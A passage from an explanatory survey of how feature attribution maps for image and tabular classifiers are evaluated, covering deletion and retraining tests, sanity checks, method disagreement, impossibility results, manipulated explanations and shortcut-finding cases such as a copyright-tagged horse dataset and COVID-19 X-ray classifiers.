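| Tag, disease, ignored feature | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Disease, ignored feature, tag | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Ignored feature, disease, tag | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

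The third map ranks the tag below a feature that has no effect, yet it has the best possible insertion area. Only the deletion test penalises this ranking, because the score doesn't fall until both substitutes are removed. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore give more weight to deletion.

On real networks, the deletion and insertion tests can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared eleven existing methods on ResNet-50. Integrated gradients had the best deletion area, 0.065, and the worst insertion area, 0.154. Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.139 and an insertion area of 0.563. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such differences to the shape of the maps. Sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in more secondary evidence. The paper favors deletion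 because it starts from the original image, whereas insertion starts far from the network's usual inputs.

### Retraining after removal

Deletion soon produces strange images too, and the probability may fall because of missingness bias rather than lost evidence. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the less accurate the new network should be. They altered each of three large image collections in 180 ways and trained five networks for each condition.

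ResNet-50 was 76.7 percent accurate on complete ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original fall therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on such images. The table shows accuracy after retraining when different methods chose which 90 percent to remove. Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding informative pixels.

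| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector, which uses no network | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad, with each gradient squared before averaging | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients | 10.4% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than chance, and so did ordinary SmoothGrad. This is partly because ranking pixels by signed attribution puts strongly negative ones last. Squaring the attributions without averaging made the three basic methods slightly better than random, but still much worse than the methods in the last two rows.

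The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network trained on the data behind the tag example uses only the tag, so the correct map highlights only the tag. When ROAR removes the tag from every image and trains a new network, that network learns to use the sign of disease and is still perfectly accurate, so the correct map appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend removing several proportions of each image, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last substitute is gone. That fall would show that the disease and the tag are substitutes, but not which of them the original network used.

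ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR result. Blurrier masks did better on all three image collections they used, and in a variant of the test called ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect on CIFAR-10. Its proposed method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM until smoothing its maps removed the difference.

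A likely reason is that a network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Some of the large lead of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad may therefore come from the shape of the region they remove.

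### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the last layer back to the first and one layer at a time with the others intact. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network predicts new images no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

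To compare maps they used rank correlations and the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which measures how alike two images look. For maps A and B, it is computed in small windows and averaged:

SSIM = [(2μAμB + c1) × (2σAB + c2)] / [(μA² + μB² + c1) × (σA² + σB² + c2)].

Here μ is the average of the pixels in the window, σ² is their variance, and σAB is the covariance between the maps. The small constants c1 and c2 prevent division by zero. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.0003 between a gradient map and random noise.

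| Method | After random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, but SSIM stays high | Changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the object |

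Guided Grad-CAM also stayed almost the same after the reset. On an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation map of a trained network was almost identical to that of a random one. With integrated gradients, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been reset, although the correlation between the signed attributions before and after the reset fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, as Smilkov and colleagues had warned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the backward gradients unmodified were sensitive to it.

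SSIM is a poor basis for ranking the methods whose maps do change after a reset, because noise lowers SSIM and can make a map seem to have changed more than it has. Binder and colleagues warned about such noisy maps, and they prove that SSIM's expected size is smallest when the two maps are uncorrelated. Suppose the maps before and after a reset contain the same pattern, but each also has independent noise with nine times the pattern's variance. If their averages are equal and the constants in SSIM are negligible, SSIM is 2 × 1 / (10 + 10) = 0.1, although the pattern has not changed. Smooth maps can keep a high SSIM even when the pattern does change, which may be why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's even though Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed.

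Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. When an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map could highlight. A random network may respond to the digit too, so its map can resemble the correct one even if the method has no fault. They argue that the task influences both the trained network and the test image, which confounds the comparison.

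They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one would not. In one task, each image joined a picture from one group of five classes, such as an espresso, to a picture from another group, such as a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. When a network had been trained on these pairs to about 77 percent accuracy, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both pictures. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both showed this difference and so passed the test.

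The result refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples, and guided backpropagation did fail on ordinary images, which are what developers usually have to explain. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing the test means little, since it gives no reason to prefer one of these two methods to the other.

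### Tasks with known answers

Yona and Greenfeld knew which maps were correct because they had built the tasks themselves. Other researchers use the same idea to measure the accuracy of attributions directly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes contain no information about the class, so any attribution to them counts as an error. In ordinary photographs, the background often helps identify the class, because many classes usually appear in the same surroundings. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for similar tests on time series. The software adds a distinguishing pattern in a known time window and measures how well the attributions pick out that window.

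Some synthetic tasks even supply the correct number for each feature. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates examples with 20 features, of which five determine the class through known weights w and the rest are noise. The correct share for feature j is

|wj × (xj − average of xj)| / (sum of the same quantity over the five features).

A feature with a weight of 2 that is 1 above its average contributes 2, and a feature with a weight of 0.5 that is 2 above its average contributes 1. If no other features differ from their averages, the correct shares are two thirds and one third.

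These answers describe the rule that generated the data, but a trained network may have learned a different one. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that the two aren't guaranteed to match when the network is imperfect. They may differ even when the network fits the data perfectly. The scores x1, x2 and min(1, x1 + x2) all fit the data behind the tag example, but the correct map is different for each. *XAI-Units* therefore argues for networks with hand-chosen weights, like the one in the tag example. Their behaviour is known exactly, but they are much simpler than the networks that people need to explain.

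The known answer also depends on how its designers define importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it by intervention, as the marginal contribution of one component to the prediction. If each feature in the tag example is a separate component, the correct answer at (1,1) is (0,0), the same as occlusion gives, so a map that missed the tag would count as correct.

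Results from one synthetic task may not carry over even to a similar one. Two such tasks each combined a relevant half with an irrelevant one in random positions. Gradients highlighted only the picture that determined the label in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, but they highlighted both halves in BlockMNIST, where Shah and colleagues paired a digit with a meaningless pattern. Failure on such a task is a good reason for caution, since the method has gone wrong under easy conditions, but success is weak evidence that the method will work on hospital X-rays.

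### When methods disagree

Without a correct map, people often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mainly about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, including:

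- feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common;
- rank agreement, the share that also have the same position in both;
- rank correlation, which compares the order of all the features.

If one method ranks a defendant's age first, prior offences second and sex third, and another swaps the first two, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is only one third.

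Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on two tables of personal data, a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. These are some of the averages for news and photographs.

| Explanations compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News, most pairs of methods | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Under 0.1 |
| News, gradient and gradient times input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
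| Photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP on image regions | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

The sentences averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The methods agreed more than that, but not enough for someone to rely on the exact order. They also disagreed more about loan applicants, who had 20 features, than about criminal defendants, who had seven. The results for photographs show how much agreement depends on the unit of explanation, since LIME and Kernel SHAP had only a few large regions to rank.

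Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. On the tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Only the second pair takes the feature's own value into account. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two such explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms a person prefers. A developer can still ask which explanation suits the question at hand, such as whether removing a feature would change the score.

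In practice, people seem to choose explanation methods on weaker grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time it appeared and gradient times input 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favours plausible maps, which can hide the network's use of a shortcut.

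*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the tag example, occlusion, the gradient and gradient times input all give (0,0) at (1,1), and all miss the tag.

### The same output by a different route

Another weakness of deletion and insertion is that neither measures what happens inside the network. A partly masked image may produce the original prediction through units that played no part in it when the image was unmasked. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

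Another version of the tag network shows how this can happen. It has two hidden units, t = x2 and s = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its score is s + t. The four scores are the same as before. At (1,1), s is 0 and t is 1, so the whole score comes from the tag. Keeping only the sign of disease changes s to 1 and t to 0. The score is still 1, but it now comes from s, which was inactive for the original image. A map that ranked the sign of disease first would get a perfect result on an insertion test.

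To find out how far this can go, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimises the insertion curve directly. It searches for five nested masks that replace between 10 and 90 percent of an image while keeping the score as high as possible, then averages them to produce the attribution map. Zhang and McMillan then check for rerouting in two ways.

The first check switches off the feature maps in the last block that supported the original prediction. Starting from the complete image, it sets feature maps to zero one after another, each time choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most, until the probability has halved. It then repeats the insertion test without them:

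ρ = insertion area with these feature maps off / insertion area with the network intact.

A high ρ means that most of the result survives without the original support. In the small network above, the supporting unit is t. With t off, a map that ranks the disease first has insertion scores of 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 1, so ρ is 0.5. A map that ranks the tag first has scores of 0 throughout, so ρ is 0. This check distinguishes the two maps, which deletion and insertion could not do.

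The other check runs the method on an all-black image, with each of the other 999 classes as the target in turn. Since the image contains no evidence, the network should not predict the target class. The results are for ResNet-50.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | ρ | Requested class predicted from black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | – |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | – |
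| Extremal perturbations | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 | – |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |

EQO had by far the best insertion area, but its maps were fragmented and could make the network classify a black image as almost any class. It kept 82 percent of its insertion area without the original support (ρ = 0.822). In a test on VGG-16, switching off the same number of random feature maps had almost no effect on any method, so the other methods' low ρ values come from which feature maps were off, not how many. EQO also had the worst deletion area in the table, so a developer who ran both standard tests would have had some warning.

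Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any update during the search for masks that would push a unit's value further from its value on the complete image. The version in the table lost most of EQO's advantage on insertion and brought ρ back to the level of the existing methods. None of those methods showed rerouting comparable to EQO's, so the danger is greatest for methods that optimise the test used to judge them.

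Zhang and McMillan don't give a value of ρ below which an explanation counts as faithful. The measure also depends on the layer they choose and on setting units to zero, which can itself create unnatural activity. It worked less well on the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where they masked image patches instead of feature maps. EQO's ratio there was 0.453, slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.467, although the black-image check still exposed EQO in 99.5 percent of cases.

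## What can be inferred from an attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attributions from integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods do not reliably predict what would happen if the input changed, unless the user knows more about the network. People often use them this way, inferring from a positive number for a loan applicant's income that a higher income would raise the score, or from a zero that income makes no difference.

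If a network has one input feature and the baseline is 0, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be f(x) − f(0). The attribution therefore depends only on the score at x and at 0, not on how the score behaves near x.

| Score | Input | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | 1 | 0 | 2π, about 6.3 |
| 4x(1 − x) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −2 |

The sine function has an attribution of zero where its score is changing fastest. The other function has a positive attribution, but raising the feature would lower the score.

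### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near the input, the class includes models that behave that way there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.
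- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest. If the question is about changes of at most δ in a feature, some baseline values of that feature must differ from the input by more than δ. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel and a small δ.
- The user chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls", from the attribution alone.

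Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both refer to the least favourable model for which the hypothesis holds. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The specificity and sensitivity of a perfect test add up to 2. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. Using the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to be better than random guessing.

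The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the input can change by up to 0.1. Near the input, one model's score is x − 1, which rises with x, and the other's is 1 − x, which falls. Both scores are 0 at the input. From x = 0.9, each model's score follows a straight line back to 0 at the baseline. Both attributions are then 0, so no rule based on the attribution can distinguish the models. If the lines end at −3 instead, both attributions are 3. The same construction works for one feature within a sum, so linearity extends the argument to many features.

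### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, with scores of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 in which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign at least 28 percent of the time. The main theorem does not cover models this simple.

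Linear models do not have this problem. If the score is a weighted sum, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the user can recover the slope exactly. For any smooth model, the plain gradient is also informative about the effect of very small input changes, but how small they must be depends on the model. For sin(2πx) at x = 1, the gradient predicts that adding 0.1 will raise the score by 0.63, and the true rise is 0.59. For an increase of 0.5, it predicts a rise of 3.1, but the true change is zero.

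The theorem also concerns only questions about behaviour near the input. In the tag example, integrated gradients gives the tag an attribution of 0.5 at (1,1). This is a false alarm if the question is whether the score responds to the tag near that input, but it still points to a real fault.

### Experiments on trained networks

To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. Five contained tabular data on subjects such as wine, credit applications and chess, and three contained small images. For 20 test examples, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. The results showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers then tried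 to answer both questions from the attributions alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples small changes around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence against attribution maps as people use them, because each question concerned a single pixel, while people look for highlighted regions, and because the SHAP values for images came from blocking out groups of pixels.

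*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a related comparison for features inside a model. The researchers obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features, and changed them directly to measure their effects. Closer agreement among attribution methods did not indicate closer agreement with these effects. Attributions identified inserted sentiment at rates well above chance but failed to locate deletions.

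### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on the inputs it concerns. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the score can rise from zero to at least ε when p features each increase by at most δ. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate L, any such rise extends over a region up to 2ε/L wide in each feature, and random inputs will eventually land in it. With n random inputs, the probability of finding the rise is

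1 − [1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p]^n.

The test never finds a rise where there is none. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the inner fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a better than 90 percent chance of finding the rise for one feature. Ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, take roughly 20,000 runs, and twenty take about 200 million.

Even these figures are optimistic if the score peaks at the edge of the allowed range, because part of the region then lies outside it. If the peak is in a corner, the fraction falls to 0.2 and ten features take about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that any method that only queries the network and must work for every model in such a class cannot avoid some exponential growth.

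A developer who already suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag can test this with far fewer model runs, because removing the whole tag treats all its pixels as one feature. Most of the runs are needed only when the developer doesn't know where to look, so an attribution map can still save work by suggesting what to test.

### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility result concerns what an attribution for one network implies about other networks trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They would like a ranking to be:

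- faithful, so that it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance;
- stable, so that it stays the same when the model is retrained;
- complete, so that it orders every pair without ties. This is a different property from the completeness of attributions.

The paper, published in May 2026, proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and the feature a network relies on most can vary between training runs. In the data behind the tag example, the sign of disease and the tag always occur together, so training could produce the score x1 or x2. A faithful ranking puts the sign of disease first for one network and the tag first for the other. A stable ranking must use the same order for both networks, and a complete one cannot rank the two features equally.

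The main assumption is that training can produce models with opposite orders of feature importance. Caraker and colleagues derive this for features that are interchangeable in the data, if training is random and has no built-in bias toward any of them. For neural networks, the result requires training to make one of the correlated features dominant. If every training run produced min(1, x1 + x2), the features would always be equally important and the contradiction would not arise.

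Their remedy gives up completeness. It trains M models from different random starting points, averages each feature's importance, and allows ties. To decide whether two features differ, it computes

Z = (average difference in importance) / (σ / √M),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. A value between −1.96 and 1.96 counts as a tie. If the average difference is 0.15σ, 25 models give Z = 0.75, so the features tie. Keeping the risk of the wrong order below 5 percent would take about 120 models.

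In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, single models ranked pairs of correlated features in opposite orders 18.7 percent of the time. Averaging attributions over 25 models reduced this to 3.7 percent. Averaging can reduce reversals only if one feature is more important on average. If two features are interchangeable, the order of their averages is also due to chance, so the only stable ranking is a tie.

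The average SHAP values over retrained networks describe what training tends to produce, but a developer usually needs to debug one particular network. If that network's score is x2, it relies entirely on the tag, yet the average could give the tag and another feature equal importance. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers debugging a deployed model also report its own SHAP values, with a warning that they may be unstable.

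### Inputs altered to change the map

Someone can also change an attribution map deliberately. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjusted the pixels of a photograph to minimise

(difference between its map and a target map)² + γ × (change in the network's outputs)²,

where γ sets how strongly the search keeps the outputs constant. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images for each. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The changes to the images were hardly visible, no classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

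Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the creases in a ReLU network, where the slope can change abruptly while the score hardly moves. Their defence leaves the network unchanged but replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz)).

A smaller β gives a smoother curve, and changes in the gradient's direction are provably limited in proportion to β. Values around 1 worked well, largely restoring the original maps and making new attacks harder. In the tag example, β = 1 gives each feature a gradient of 0.27 at (1,1), so the map also shows the tag despite saturation. With β = 10 the gradient is only 0.00005, so whether the tag is visible depends on β.

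*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the defence during training, combining softplus units with penalties on large weights and on curvature. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees, for 12 attribution methods, that no change to the input within a certain distance alters the certified map. These defences protect against altered inputs, but a developer who wants to hide a fault can alter the network itself.

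### Networks altered to change the map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers with a penalty on the classifiers' explanations. To hide the original evidence, for example, they penalised any attribution to the pixels that had ranked highest. The table shows results for ResNet-50 when they targeted Grad-CAM. They measured success on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, except for the swap, which they tested on 200 composite images containing both objects.

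| Aim of the alteration | Maps successfully changed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 76.1% |
| Highlight the edge of the image | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Hide the pixels that ranked highest | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| Move the centre of the map | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" | 76.0% and 87.5% | 75.9% |

The swap almost always failed on another network, DenseNet-121. SmoothGrad was also harder to manipulate, and a visually convincing change lowered VGG-19's top-five accuracy by about ten percentage points.

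The new maps might have been correct if the alteration had changed which pixels the network used. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet-121 they had altered to hide the pixels its original map ranked highest. Removing pixels in the original map's order affected the original and altered networks almost identically. Removing them in the altered map's order did worse than removing them in random order, so a deletion test could have exposed the manipulation.

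Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why gradient maps can be manipulated so much. Training data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are input features, so the data do not determine the model's slopes in the remaining directions. They prove that another model can give the same output on all the data while its gradient map comes close to almost any chosen target. In their experiments, they made the maps look like the number 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

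Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision:

score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax.

The gradient now makes income and tax look far more important than gender.

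As a defence, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. Both versions of the loan model then have a gradient of about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), which reveals the bias. Estimating these directions takes a lot of computation, about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

The defence has a more serious drawback for finding shortcuts. In the data behind the tag example, the two features vary only together. A sound network with the score x1 has the gradient (1, 0), and one that relies entirely on the tag has (0, 1). The defence turns both into (0.5, 0.5), so a developer can no longer tell the two networks apart by their gradients.

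Querying the loan model directly avoids this problem. Changing an applicant's gender from female to male, with income and tax fixed, raises the score by 1.8 in both versions, which multiplies the odds of getting a loan by six.

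## Finding shortcuts in trained networks

Researchers have found shortcuts in real classifiers whose test results showed no fault. They often call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he couldn't see a human face. An attribution map may suggest which feature a classifier relies on, but to confirm a suspected shortcut, researchers have to run the same kind of test by removing that feature and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

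### A horse classifier that relied on a tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It summarises small patches of texture in several regions of the image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

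The network and the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the photographs that contain a horse above the rest, was 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same horse-themed website and so had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, which had gone unnoticed for years.

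The maps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and editing the photographs confirmed this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

They expected the classifier to fail on horses in the real world. Their evidence comes from comparing groups of PASCAL test photographs, not from testing it on new ones. The classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The tagged photographs came from one website and might have been easier, but then the neural network should also have done better on them, and it did about equally well on both groups.

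Comparing accuracy between groups of images can mislead when two features occur together. Both classifiers did better on photographs with show-jumping hurdles, but these photographs also showed the horses head-on in mid-jump. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles, while the network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not use the hurdles. Erasing the hurdles would test this more directly.

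### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on the source of the X-ray

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they had learned. Their first data set followed common practice, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. As in the tag example, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. The second data set, which was meant to be better, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from one region of Spain, though from different periods and partly different hospitals.

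DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on unseen X-rays from its own data set and on X-rays from the other one. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive X-ray a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On outside data, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The first network lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost roughly 60 percent.

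A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler models did no better on outside data. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which made the labels in the two data sets more comparable.

To find the shortcuts, they used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were the COVID-19-negative X-rays from the training data. These correspond to (0,0) in the tag example, a baseline that reveals the tag. On the real X-rays, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted image corners, laterality markers (letters that mark the patient's left or right side), and arrows that appeared only in the X-rays collected from publications and websites.

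DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The networks were trained to restore the original image when applied in turn, which discouraged unnecessary changes. They altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included features the classifiers used, but this test doesn't show which alterations mattered.

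Editing one feature at a time gave more specific evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive X-rays. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The networks' scores are log-odds, which are also shown in the table as probabilities of COVID-19.

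| Edit | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 |
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 |
| Negative X-ray with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 |

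These edits show that the markers and the position of the shoulders strongly affected the score. But no edit moved the probability across 50 percent, so no single shortcut determined the diagnosis in these X-rays. Either real signs of disease or other shortcuts kept the positive X-ray's score high.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting COVID-19 itself. About half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest may also have depended on shortcuts. The patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both data sets, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. These findings make it plausible that the networks still relied on shortcuts on outside data, but they do not measure how much the shortcuts contributed.

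Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while better data had a very sizable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative X-rays. Developers can also check the data before training a network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If a detector can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, its property is a shortcut in the data. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

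### Searching many maps at once

Nobody can inspect a map for every image in a large data set, and a few examples may miss an unusual strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a class into groups so that a person has to look at only a few from each. It works in five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
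2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells.
3. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps. The similarity wij is 1 if either map is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 if not.
4. Find the groups by spectral clustering, which analyses the network of similarities.
5. Plot the maps so that similar ones lie close together, and have a person inspect examples from each group.

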